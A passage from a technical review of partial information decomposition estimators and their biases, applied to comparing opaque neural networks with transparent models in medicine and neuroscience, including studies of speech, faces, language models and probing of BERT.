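| 0.56 synergistic | 0.14 synergistic, 0.07 redundant, 0.01 unique | 0.15 synergistic, 0.11 redundant, 0.04 unique |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the estimators give similar relative values and are consistent with the truth. The largest estimated part is the correct one in each row. But the neural estimator recovered barely half of the redundant and unique information, and the binned estimator recovered less than a third. In the last test, the neural estimator classed more than a third of the information it detected as redundant, although the two sources had no redundant information. These errors run in the opposite direction to sampling bias. Binning discards information, and a classifier misses what it has not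 learned, so a low estimate for an opaque model may only mean that the estimator was weak.

### Gaussian formulas

If each model's signal is jointly Gaussian with the target, variances and correlations are enough to calculate BROJA. This suits continuous targets such as brain recordings. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) introduced an estimator that searches among Gaussian arrangements of the errors. At the time, nobody knew whether a non-Gaussian arrangement could give a lower minimum. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) proved that none can and introduced a faster search. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) then derived a formula that needs no search.

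The formula compares how much variance in the target each model leaves unexplained. It first finds directions in the target along which the two models' errors can be compared one at a time. Let λ be the variance that T leaves in one of these directions, divided by the variance that O leaves. Then

Uni(O) = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λ),

where the sum runs over the directions. Suppose the target has two independent parts with a variance of 1 each. O leaves variances of 0.2 and 0.5 in them, and T leaves 0.5 and 0.333. O then has ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) = 0.66 bits of unique information about the first part, and T has ½ log₂(0.5/0.333) = 0.29 bits about the second.

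A target with only one dimension has only one such direction, so the weaker model can't have any unique information. Gaussian BROJA then gives the same answer as minimum mutual information, whatever the two models measure. The formula is also unsuitable for yes-or-no outcomes. When Lorenz and colleagues applied Gaussian PID to their three recordings of neurons, it gave extremely low information values for two of them.

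Gaussian estimates also have a sampling bias. The 2023 paper proposed the first correction, which assumed that the bias inflates synergy and the rest of the joint information by the same proportion. Lorenz and colleagues found that this left errors as large as 30% to 40% of the true joint information in their simulations. They replaced it with the average of two corrections. The first is shuffling, and the second draws new samples from the fitted Gaussian distribution and measures how far estimates from those samples exceed the value for that distribution. The average works well if N is more than 12 times the number of dimensions in each variable.

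Sheelo and colleagues' analysis of brain scans shows how large the bias can be. Eight people each viewed between 8,779 and 9,841 photographs. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was a later visual area in one hemisphere. For the left-hemisphere target, bias correction reduced the average joint information from 242 bits to 115 and synergy from 73 bits to 24. When the researchers shuffled the target, so that the true information was zero, the uncorrected estimate was still 127 bits. The correction brought each part of the shuffled decomposition to within about 1 bit of zero.

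The corrected values are still uncertain. The three brain areas together had at least 2,813 dimensions, so the rule of thumb would require more than 11,000 photographs per person. Sheelo and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of speed, and say the correction would need to be validated at this scale before it could support conclusions about the brain. The correction needed 656 decompositions, which took 14.5 minutes with the new formula and would have taken about 21 days with the search by Zhao and colleagues.

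### How much information can a sample prove?

An estimate of 115 bits from fewer than 10,000 cases is possible only because the Gaussian formula assumes a particular shape for the data. Without such an assumption, an analyst can prove much less from a sample. Suppose two variables share 100 bits, and the analyst has 1,000 cases. Suppose also that a second population is a fixed list of ten million cases drawn at random from the first. A random sample of 1,000 cases from the list contains a repeat only about 5% of the time, and otherwise looks like a sample from the original population. But variables drawn from a list of ten million cases can share at most log₂(10,000,000), or about 23 bits. Because the analyst can't tell the two populations apart, no method that is valid for every distribution can reliably certify more than about 23 bits.

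Doubling the sample raises this ceiling by only two bits. The ceiling is about 30 bits for 9,000 photographs, so most of the 115 bits depend on the Gaussian assumption. This limit matters when the target is a brain scan or the activations of another network, but not when it is a yes-or-no outcome, which carries at most 1 bit.

### Normalizing flows

Zhao and colleagues extend the Gaussian method to non-Gaussian data with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform data reversibly, so no information is lost. Separate flows transform O, T and Y, and are trained to make the pairs (Y,O) and (Y,T) as close to Gaussian as possible. The analyst then applies the Gaussian calculation to the transformed data. The result also holds for the original data, because transforming each variable separately and reversibly does not change any part of the decomposition.

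The method assumes that such transformations can make the pairs nearly Gaussian, which isn't always true. For example, a patient's risk may be high when a reading is either very low or very high. A continuous, reversible transformation of a single reading can only stretch, squeeze or flip its scale, so the relation stays U-shaped. A Gaussian distribution can only describe a straight-line relation, so it would miss most of the information. The proof that the transformations preserve information covers only continuous variables, not yes-or-no outcomes.

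### Nearest neighbours

Another approach needs neither bins nor Gaussian distributions. It estimates how densely the cases lie around each point from the distance to the point's nearest neighbours. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland et al., 2024) adapts an established nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information to measure redundancy. Shared exclusions defines redundancy by the information that the statement "O = o or T = t" gives about the outcome, so the method counts a case as a neighbour if its outcome is close and at least one of its two signals is close. For mutual information, both signals have to be close.

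Ehrlich and colleagues tested the estimator on four simple systems with known answers, and it converged to the right values given enough data. It converged more slowly with more dimensions and with more information. They then applied it to 100,000 points from a simulated energy system, with temperature and wind speed as the sources and the net energy transfer to the electricity grid as the target. They estimated that 1.36 of the 2.32 bits of information the sources jointly carried about the target were synergistic.

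The estimate depends on how the analyst scales the two sources relative to each other. For mutual information, this dependence disappears as the sample grows, but for continuous shared exclusions it remains even in an infinite sample, because "close in O" and "close in T" are part of the definition. Changing the units of one model's signal but not the other's can therefore change their redundancy.

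The definition can also give strange results for continuous variables. In one test system, the target is almost a copy of the first source, and the second source is unrelated to both. The exact calculation nevertheless gives 5.5 bits of redundancy and −5.5 bits of unique information for the unrelated source. More data can't help, because the estimator converges to the value the definition prescribes.

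### Formulas without a search

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2024), in *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition*, use the redundancy formula from the previous section, which needs no optimisation for binned data. An analyst can calculate it directly from the pairs (Y,O) and (Y,T). In every error pattern of the running example, the formula gives 0.358 bits of unique information for O. With nested errors, O adds only 0.253 bits of information about Y to what T provides, so synergy must be −0.105 bits.

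*Shannon invariants* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) uses measures that do not require choosing a definition of redundancy. One of them, the average degree of redundancy, is the information each source provides alone, summed over sources and divided by the information they provide jointly. It is the average number of sources that can individually provide a given piece of the information. In the running example it is 1.52 for nested errors, 1.27 for independent errors and 1.12 if the models are never both wrong.

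For two models, this measure is a rescaled version of co-information, so it does not measure unique information. It is more useful with many sources, because a full PID requires too much computation for more than a handful. Sampling bias still affects it. Small samples inflate the joint information in the denominator the most, which makes models look less redundant than they are.

### How bins and clusters change the answer

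Suppose the opaque model O and the transparent model T are identical. Both sort patients into the same four equally large groups, with risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Each provides 0.325 bits of information about the outcome, and neither has any that the other lacks. Now suppose an analyst keeps all four groups for O but merges T's into "low" and "high", perhaps because a transparent score seems to need fewer bins. T's two groups have risks of 20% and 80% and provide 0.278 bits. O now appears to have 0.047 bits of unique information, under every definition that doesn't allow negative parts.

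Using the same number of bins isn't enough to prevent this. If O and T are identical, but the analyst merges O's groups into "low" and "high" and separates only T's highest-risk group from the rest, O appears to add 0.130 bits to T and T appears to add 0.023 bits to O, only because the cut-offs differ.

Clustering raises the same problem for a network's activations. A clustering algorithm groups cases by overall similarity, which may have little to do with the outcome. For example, activations in a medical network might differ mainly with the recording device, and each cluster could then mix patients who differ in a small way that predicts death. Using more clusters would preserve more of that difference, but the bias of the synergy estimate grows with the square of the number of clusters. An analyst should therefore report how the estimate changes with that number.

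Changing coordinates can also change a PID, even when the total information stays the same. Liang and colleagues simulated two clouds of points in a plane, one for each outcome, and measured how much each coordinate reveals about which cloud a point came from. With horizontal and vertical position as the sources, redundancy and synergy were highest when the clouds lay along a diagonal. With angle and signed distance from the centre as the sources, there was no redundancy. The difference arises because each polar coordinate mixes the two original ones, not because of estimation error. The two sources therefore have to be meaningful units, such as two separate models, rather than arbitrary halves of one network's activations.

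### Why continuous activations give infinite or meaningless values

If a continuous target is an exact function of a continuous signal, their mutual information is infinite, because the signal determines every decimal place of the target. This happens when measuring how much a network's activations reveal about its own numerical output. Ehrlich and colleagues keep the information finite in their test cases by adding a little noise to the target. When the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.01, a target that copies the signal shares 6.64 bits with it. Noise of 0.1 would give 3.33 bits and noise of 0.001 would give 9.97, so the result depends mostly on how much noise the researcher adds.

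Mutual information with a yes-or-no outcome is always finite, but it can still be meaningless. If a network never gives two different inputs the same activations, the activations retain everything in the input, so they have as much information about the outcome as the raw ECG does. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, because mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract.

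In a sample of 1,000 patients, each patient has a slightly different set of activations, so every set occurs with only one outcome. A plug-in estimate of mutual information therefore treats the outcome as certain once the activations are known, and gives the full 1 bit if half the patients had the outcome. Patient record numbers would give the same estimate, because they are also unique. If the transparent model's output is also continuous and has no ties, it gets 1 bit too, and the analyst will conclude that all the information is redundant. A meaningful estimate requires limiting precision by adding noise, binning the values or restricting the class of predictors.

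### Analysing predictions instead of features

Second-level analysis avoids most of these difficulties. The analyst trains one predictor of Y on the opaque model's activations and another on the transparent model's features, then applies both to held-out cases. O and T now stand for these two predictions. A table with ten bins per variable replaces thousands of dimensions, and 1,000 such cases are enough for a corrected estimate. Daube, Ince and Gross used this approach to decompose competing predictions of brain activity.

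Lorenz and colleagues treated ten neurons at a time as one source, used a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to reduce their activity to a simpler signal, and binned the result. Their corrections gave accurate estimates of redundancy and synergy even with few trials. They describe the analysis as preliminary and leave open how best to combine partial information decomposition (PID) with methods that reduce neural activity in this way.

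The analysis can only find information that the predictions have kept. Suppose a predictor always gives the exact probability of a yes-or-no outcome Y given O. Two values of O that give the same probability are equally informative about Y, so merging them loses none of the information that O provides by itself. BROJA's unique and redundant information depend only on what each model provides by itself, so they don't change either. But synergy can disappear completely. In an exclusive-or, both predictors give 50% in every case, so the analysis finds no information about Y.

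Real predictors are imperfect, which affects the other parts too. If the predictor built on T's features is right in 70% of cases when 80% is possible, T's estimated information falls from 0.278 to 0.119 bits. O's estimated unique information under BROJA then rises from 0.253 to 0.412 bits, even though O has not changed. A careless fit to the transparent features therefore makes the opaque model look better, so the analyst should put as much effort into fitting the transparent features as the opaque ones.

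A hospital choosing between two finished risk scores loses nothing by ignoring information that the network computed and then discarded, because doctors would see only the scores.

### Checks on an estimate

Reliable estimates first require data that were not used to build the models. A network that has memorised its training patients predicts their outcomes perfectly, so it would appear to have a full bit of information about a balanced binary outcome. The bins, clusters and predictors should also be chosen using separate data. When patients have several recordings each, all of a patient's recordings should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the network can score well by recognising patients.

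Shuffling the data shows how much information the method reports when there is none. Randomly reassigning the outcomes is the right control for I(Y;O), but it also destroys T's real information about the outcome. To test whether O adds anything to T, the analyst can shuffle O's readings only among cases in the same T bin. This preserves T's relation to the outcome, so anything O still appears to add is estimation error. In the example with ten bins and 1,000 cases, these shuffles would give about 0.065 bits on average, so an estimate of 0.07 bits from the real data would be no evidence that O adds anything.

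Sometimes the data contain a natural control. Lorenz and colleagues analysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 30 people, including a period just before an image appeared, when the activity can't contain information about the image. The uncorrected estimates for that period still showed both information and synergy, and the corrections removed them. After the image appeared, the corrections removed almost 17 times as much synergy as they left.

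An analyst can test the whole procedure on synthetic data with a known answer, provided they resemble the real data. The estimators of Liang and colleagues were perfect on two-bit logical functions but missed much of the information in high-dimensional sources. Suitable synthetic data would match the real data in number of cases, share of positive outcomes and number of dimensions. The analyst could generate one version with nested errors and another with independent errors, then check whether the method can distinguish them.

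Using several estimators also helps if their errors differ, but estimators that use the same bins will share any error the bins cause. Extrapolation and shuffling give rough upper and lower limits for synergy in binned data, though Lorenz and colleagues have not proved that the errors always have those signs. They also repeated their analyses on half of each recording and got almost identical corrected results.

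Finally, an estimate needs an interval, because removing the bias doesn't remove random error. With 1,000 cases from the running example with independent errors, the estimate of I(Y;O) has a bias of less than 0.001 bits, because each signal has only two values. The random error is much larger, and a 95% interval for O's unique information under BROJA would run from about 0.18 to 0.33 bits.

The interval is hardest to interpret when the true value is zero, as it is for the two 80% models under BROJA. In any sample of 1,000 cases, one of them will do better by chance. Since unique information can't be negative, this difference always counts as unique information for the better model, and the estimates for the two models will add up to at least 0.029 bits on average. Shuffling the outcomes wouldn't reveal this error, because the models provide almost no information about shuffled outcomes and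 so can't differ by much. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and would still be about 0.003 bits with 100,000 cases.

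## What has neuroscience found by comparing opaque and transparent models?

In neuroscience, the target Y is usually a recording of brain activity or a person's responses in an experiment. Researchers describe each sound or picture with numbers called features, fit an equation that predicts Y from them, and test it on data they left out of the fit. Complex features may predict Y well only because they are correlated with something simpler, such as loudness, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that the brain computes them. Researchers therefore have to check whether the complex features predict anything that simple ones don't.

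### Phonemes or acoustic edges?

Phonemes are the units of sound, such as "b" and "p", that distinguish words. Earlier researchers had found that adding phonetic features to a plain description of the sound improved predictions of brain responses to speech, and many took this as a sign that the brain sorts sound into phonemes. In *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, Daube, Ince and Gross looked for a simpler explanation. They had 24 people listen to a 55-minute story and recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields it produces outside the head.

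The benchmark model combined a spectrogram, which gives the sound energy in 31 frequency bands over time, with 23 features describing how a speaker produces each phoneme, such as the position of the tongue. The phonetic features require a transcript and a linguist's categories. The simpler model combined the same spectrogram with how fast the energy in each band rises. Sudden rises are called acoustic edges, and a computer can calculate them from the sound alone. This comparison has the same form as one between an opaque and a transparent model, although neither model here is opaque in the way a neural network is.

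The phonetic features raised the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 0.009 over the spectrogram alone, which confirmed the earlier finding. But a single feature that marked when each phoneme began, but not which one it was, raised it by 0.008. Acoustic edges raised it by about 0.017, and adding the phonetic features to them raised the correlation by only another 0.001.

Daube, Ince and Gross then applied PID to the held-out predictions to see whether the models succeeded at the same moments in the story. The table gives the results as shares of the information that the benchmark's predictions carried about the MEG signal.

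| Features added to the spectrogram | Redundant with the benchmark | Unique to these features | Unique to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic edges | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Phoneme onset times | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 455 filters for patterns in time and pitch | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The comparison favoured the benchmark because the researchers had retrained every model on the brain location that best suited the phonetic features. They got nearly the same result from public scalp electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of 13 other people. The redundant share was 0.98, and the unique shares were 0.16 for acoustic edges and 0.02 for the benchmark.

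These figures define redundancy as common change in surprisal, which allows negative parts, so a unique share near zero doesn't by itself rule out a real contribution. The phonetic predictions add their unique information plus the synergy to what the acoustic ones provide. The synergy was about a hundredth of the redundancy and no larger than chance would produce, so the sum is close to zero. That sum doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined.

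The same study also reinterpreted the finding in *Dynamic Encoding of Acoustic Features in Neural Responses to Continuous Speech* (Khalighinejad, Cruzatto da Silva and Mesgarani, 2017) that EEG responses to phonemes fall into groups that match phonetic categories. Daube, Ince and Gross could likewise distinguish vowels, nasals, plosives and fricatives using MEG responses to 34,562 phonemes. They then ran a PID with phoneme class as the target and two sources, the recorded activity and the activity predicted by a model of loudness alone. The recording contained no information about phoneme class beyond what was in the loudness-based prediction. Decoding a category from brain activity is therefore weak evidence that the brain computes that category, unless the same decoding fails on activity simulated from simpler features.

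The three researchers acknowledge that they can't prove that phonetic features have no unique information, since another analysis might isolate a part of the response that those features predict better. The result also depended on details of the simple model. When they used a spectrogram that didn't compress loudness the way the ear does, the predictions were worse and the pattern of results changed.

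### Later evidence for phonemes

In *Attention Differentially Affects Acoustic and Phonetic Feature Encoding in a Multispeaker Environment*, Teoh, Ahmed and Lalor (2022) challenged this conclusion using the same kinds of acoustic features. Fourteen people heard two Sherlock Holmes stories at once, one read by a man and the other by a woman, and paid attention to only one. Adding 19 phonetic features to a model that already used the spectrogram and acoustic edges improved its predictions of the EEG for the attended story (p = 0.004), but not for the ignored one (p = 0.20). The improvement remained when the model already included phoneme onset times, so it depended on which phonemes people heard, not just when they heard them.

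Teoh and colleagues used joint models and partial correlations instead of PID. Those two methods count synergy as part of what a feature adds, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Daube, Ince and Gross found almost no synergy or unique information. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from the voices used. When one narrator reads a whole story, a "b" sounds much the same each time, so phonetic and acoustic features carry nearly the same information. A man's "b" and a woman's "b" differ more, which makes it easier to separate a response to the phonetic category from a response to the sound. If so, both results could be correct, and how much unique information the phonetic features carry would depend on the speech the researchers chose.

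Teoh and colleagues also argue that a purely acoustic effect should have appeared for the ignored story too. This argument is weaker because, as they concede, attention might strengthen the response to some acoustic features more than others. Their data for the ignored story were also too noisy to rule out an effect.

Other work finds small gains from different features. Tezcan, Weissbart and Martin, in *A tradeoff between acoustic and linguistic feature encoding in spoken language comprehension*, played Dutch and French audiobooks to 24 Dutch speakers who understood almost no French. They started with a model that used a spectrogram and acoustic edges, then added phoneme onsets, how surprising each phoneme was given the word so far, and how uncertain the next one was. Together, the three additions raised accuracy by about 9% of its average value in Dutch and about 3% in French. The larger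 gain in Dutch suggests that understanding the language matters. These results don't contradict the earlier benchmark, which used tongue positions rather than surprise and uncertainty.

*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* describes a third approach, which removes from the MEG signal everything that loudness and pitch can predict, then decodes phonetic features from the rest. The analysis did not control for acoustic edges in separate frequency bands, so some of their effect could remain.

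The evidence is therefore consistent with a small response to phonemes that simple acoustics don't explain. Daube, Ince and Gross don't rule it out, since their analysis gave a 71% probability that adding phonetic features to acoustic edges improved predictions at all. Their stronger result is that a much simpler model achieved most of the advantage people had credited to phonemes.

### Neural networks and the shape of a face

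The next comparison does involve opaque models. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied how 14 people judged faces from memory. In each trial, a participant saw six computer-generated faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant completed 7,200 trials, 1,800 for each of four colleagues.

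The faces came from a generative model, a program that draws a face from numbers that describe its three-dimensional shape and its surface colouring, or texture. The researchers had built this model from scans of 357 people. Because they chose the numbers for each face, they knew exactly how the faces differed, and they could use the shape numbers as the transparent model T.

The opaque models were five neural networks with the same basic design but different training goals. One learned to place pictures of the same person close together, and two learned to classify faces. The other two were autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. One autoencoder had to reconstruct the face from the front even when the input showed it from the side. For each participant, Daube and colleagues fitted a linear equation that predicted the ratings from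 each network's most compressed layer. They measured how much information these predictions carried about held-out ratings, and how much of that information was also in the predictions from the shape numbers.

Networks that predicted the ratings better were more redundant with face shape. The two autoencoders predicted best, about as accurately as the shape numbers. A model that used both an autoencoder and the shape numbers predicted no better than the autoencoder alone. The texture numbers could not predict the ratings, so the successful networks probably relied on the same shape information as the participants.

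The trend across networks is weaker evidence than it seems. If no part of the decomposition is negative, redundancy can't exceed the information in either prediction, so a network that predicts badly must also have low redundancy with shape. The joint model provides better evidence, because T added nothing to the best O. Since T alone was about as accurate as O alone, O can't have added much to T either.

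This result covers only what a linear equation can extract. The program drew every test face from shape and texture numbers, with the same lighting and viewpoint, and each network calculated its activations from the picture. A network could therefore put the information in those numbers into a more convenient form, but it couldn't add any information about the face. Photographs also show hair, expressions and much else that the shape numbers leave out, so a network might well have unique information about how people judge photographed faces.

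Redundancy also didn't show that the networks would match people's choices on other kinds of faces. A much simpler model, which used the 512 main patterns of variation in the raw pixels, predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoders and had a similar overlap with face shape. Daube and colleagues then tested all the models on faces turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80, or changed to the opposite sex, and compared the models' choices with those of 12 new participants. The pixel model failed on the turned faces, although it did slightly better than the autoencoders on the aged ones. The autoencoder trained to produce front views matched people best overall.

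### Speech networks and recordings from inside the skull

Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance*, compared readable features with much larger networks. They used recordings from 1,268 electrodes on or in the brains of nine epilepsy patients, who had listened to 30 minutes of a podcast. The opaque models were Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, three speech networks with between 317 million and 964 million parameters. The transparent model combined six families of features:

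- a spectrogram
- filters for patterns in time and pitch
- the probability that someone was speaking
- phonemes
- grammatical categories
- word meaning, described by the answers to 56 yes-or-no questions

The readable features explained more than 95% of the variance in brain activity that the networks' earliest layers explained, and more than 75% of what the last layers explained. The share that only the networks explained was larger in deeper layers and in larger networks. For Whisper's final layer, this share was largest in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri, two regions associated with more abstract language processing.

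These percentages come from variance partitioning, so synergy may have made the overlap look smaller than it is. The overlap could also look too large if an equation with many features fits poorly, which lowers the joint score. Shimizu and colleagues reduced this second risk by tuning the fit separately for each family of features.

Adding the readable features improved predictions at every layer of all three networks, so no single layer contained everything in T. The deeper layers lost fine acoustic detail as they gained information about grammar and meaning. In HuBERT, for example, the first layer captured 90% of the variance that the spectrogram could explain, but this fell to 61% in later layers. Even for meaning, the networks accounted for only about 40% of what the 56 questions uniquely explained in the inferior frontal gyrus.

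It may still be possible to describe the networks' unique share in readable terms. Whisper and HuBERT received 30 seconds of sound at a time, while the readable features covered at most about 5 seconds, so a transparent model that covered a longer period might explain part of the difference. The word-meaning features are also only partly transparent, since people can read the questions but GPT-4, an opaque language model, supplied the answers.

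Synergy is less of a concern in Kolling and Toneva's comparison of a language model with readable properties of word meaning. The language model explained 0.039 of the variance in brain activity, the readable properties explained 0.028, and both together explained 0.039. Since the readable properties added nothing measurable to the language model, there was hardly any synergy to distort the split. Of the variance the language model explained, 29% was not shared with the readable properties. This is therefore a fair estimate of what the language model added, although part of it may again come from a longer context.

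Other studies also find that simple properties explain much of language models' success at predicting brain activity. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), people listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Representations that change with a word's context didn't consistently predict brain activity better than a fixed list of numbers for each word, though they did explain some variance that the fixed lists didn't. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model's most general features predicted brain activity better than its many fine-grained ones.

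Such shares depend heavily on how they are calculated. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) sorts the internal features of the language model GPT-2 XL into types, such as semantic and syntactic. According to the paper, semantic features explain 88% of the variance in brain activity that the model captures. Their unique share is 52%. Their share is 65% under a Shapley calculation, which averages a feature type's contribution over every order in which the types could enter the model.

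### Redundancy and synergy in an auditory network

In *Disentangling redundant and synergistic interactions in the alignment between auditory brains*, Ferreyra, Plegat and colleagues (2025) used a full PID to answer a different question. They recorded MEG from 21 people who each heard 300 natural sounds eight times. They compared the recordings with two nearly identical neural networks, one trained to name a sound's category and the other to predict numbers that represent the meaning of the sound's description.

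For every pair of sounds, the researchers calculated how differently the brain responded to the two sounds at each moment, and how differently each network's third layer responded. These tables of differences were the variables in the PID. The two sources were the brain's tables at two different times, and the target was the network layer's table. The analysis therefore measured whether early and late brain activity corresponded to the network in the same way, not whether one model had information that another lacked.

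On sounds chosen to make the two networks disagree, the network trained on meaning shared more information with the brain than the other network did. The two moments of brain activity also had more redundancy and more synergy about the network trained on meaning. Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that the brain may combine information about meaning over time. However, they used minimum mutual information, so synergy here is only what the less informative moment adds to the more informative one. Their choice of sounds is more useful for comparing models. On sounds chosen to make the networks agree, both networks shared about the same amount of information with the brain, so a study that used only those sounds would have found little difference between them.

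### Does the brain use the information?

A model that predicts brain activity well may describe a signal that has no effect on what a person or animal does. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) proposes intersection information as a measure of how much of the information in brain activity contributes to a choice. An animal perceives a stimulus S, such as a rough or smooth surface, researchers record a neural response R, and the animal makes a choice C. Intersection information is the part of R's information about S that also informs C.

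Redundancy, the information about C that S and R have in common, can be positive even when R has nothing to do with the stimulus. Suppose an animal responds only if a tone is high and an unrelated neuron is active, and each happens half the time, independently. The tone and the neuron have the same statistical relation to the choice, so BROJA, the definition of redundancy that Pica and colleagues use, gives 0.311 bits. None of this can be stimulus information that the animal used, because the neuron has no information about the tone.

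Pica and colleagues therefore calculate two redundancies and take the smaller:

II = min{ Red(S and R about C), Red(R and C about S) }.

The second term can't exceed R's information about the stimulus, which is zero for the unrelated neuron, so intersection information is zero too. It also can't exceed R's information about the choice, or the information the stimulus and choice have about each other.

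The first application compared two signals recorded from 299 neurons while rats used their whiskers to distinguish textures. The simple signal was the firing rate, the number of electrical spikes in a short period. The complex signal was the precise timing of the spikes, measured so that it was almost uncorrelated with the rate. A second application compared two brain areas in mice that had to report whether a sound came from the left or the right. The table gives averages in bits.

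| Signal | Information about the stimulus | Information about the choice | Intersection information | Share of stimulus information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat neurons, spike timing | 0.0090 | 0.0160 | 0.0070 | about 80% |
| Rat neurons, firing rate | 0.0085 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | about 30% |
| Mouse auditory cortex | 0.0100 | 0.0028 | 0.0023 | 24% |
| Mouse parietal cortex | 0.0050 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 73% |

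Timing and rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture, but the rats' choices reflected far more of the information in the timing. Comparing only how well each signal predicts the stimulus would not have revealed this. The contrast between the two mouse areas is less certain, because much of it comes from the auditory cortex having twice as much stimulus information, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The standard errors of the two percentages are also large, at 11 and 24 points.

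The measure depends on the animals making mistakes. If they always chose correctly, their choice would always match the stimulus, and all of a neuron's stimulus information would count as used, even if the neuron played no part in the decision. The rats were right in 77% of trials, which left enough errors to separate the effects of choice and stimulus.

Complementary information value measures how much an ideal user could gain from a signal. Intersection information instead measures how much actual choices reflect the signal, whether or not those choices are good. A rat that always picked the wrong texture would have as much intersection information as one that always picked the right one, because swapping the labels doesn't change mutual information.

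The same formula could be applied to medicine by replacing the stimulus with the outcome, the neural response with a model's score, and the animal's choice with a doctor's decision. It would then measure how much of the score's information appears in the decision, but it wouldn't show that the score influenced the decision. Pica and colleagues warn that a neuron can have high intersection information just because its activity correlates with that of other neurons that drive the choice. Similarly, a doctor who never saw the score might reach similar decisions from the same symptoms. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching neurons on or off with light, or by showing the score to only some doctors.

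## What can probes show about knowledge held only in a network's activations?

A probe is a small predictor that takes a network's activations as input. If a probe can predict sudden death from an ECG network's activations, those activations contain information about sudden death. However, they can't contain more Shannon information about it than the ECG does.

### Why activations can't carry more information than the input

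In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers whose values depend on the rest of the sentence. Let X be the sentence, O be BERT's activations for the whole sentence, and Y be a grammatical property of one of its words.

1. BERT calculates O from X. Processing a signal can't add information about anything else, a rule known as the data-processing inequality, so I(Y;O) ≤ I(Y;X).
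2. Activations are lists of real numbers, and there are far more such lists than sentences. Two different sentences therefore practically never produce the same activations.
3. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work out the sentence from the activations. This is also processing, so I(Y;X) ≤ I(Y;O).
4. The activations and the sentence therefore have exactly the same amount of information about Y.

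If the transparent reference T includes the whole input, O adds no information to it, so O's unique information and the synergy are both zero under any definition that doesn't allow negative parts. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe can reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

The comparison is more informative when T leaves out part of the input. For T, Pimentel and colleagues used fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers whatever sentence it appears in. In principle, T can be calculated from O, so T adds nothing to O and there is no synergy. Everything O adds to T is therefore unique to O, as with the nested errors in the running example. The table shows how much O adds to T for four of the eleven languages, in bits and as a share of the property's entropy.

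| Language | Gain for parts of speech | Gain for grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Korean | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Czech | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| Turkish | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, BERT beat fastText in only five languages. Most words have only one likely part of speech, so the surrounding sentence adds little information. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, BERT beat fastText in every language, and its largest advantage was 12.2%, in English.

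The negative values are impossible in theory, since the activations include everything that identifies the word. They arose because the probes were imperfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but in Turkish even the best one extracted less information from BERT than another probe extracted from fastText. Evidently some information is hard to extract, and mutual information does not measure that difficulty.

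### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does. The analyst first chooses a class of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best predictor in that class:

H_V(Y|X) = min E[ −log₂ f(Y|X) ],

where the minimum runs over the predictors f in V. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty that the signal brings:

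I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The class V must include predictors that ignore the signal, so usable information can't be negative. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and is proportional to explained variance if V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise.

Computation can increase usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because unlimited computing power could break the code. But a program that only analyses ordinary language can predict the topic from the decrypted text and not from the encrypted one, so decryption increases the information the program can use.

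A network can do the same on a small scale. Suppose the input is two fair bits, A and B, and Y is their exclusive-or. A linear classifier given only A and B can do no better than guess. If a network computes the product A × B and keeps it alongside the two bits, a linear classifier can predict Y perfectly, because Y = A + B − 2(A × B). The table gives the usable information, in bits.

| What the classifier sees | Linear classifier | Classifier with a hidden layer |
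|---|---|---|
| Input (A and B) | 0 | 1 |
| Activations (A, B and A × B) | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from the activations | 1 | 0 |

An opaque model can add information even when the reference includes its whole input, because its activations can hold the result of a computation that the chosen class of predictors can't do. The amount measured therefore depends on that class, and the same activations can add 1 bit for one class and nothing for another.

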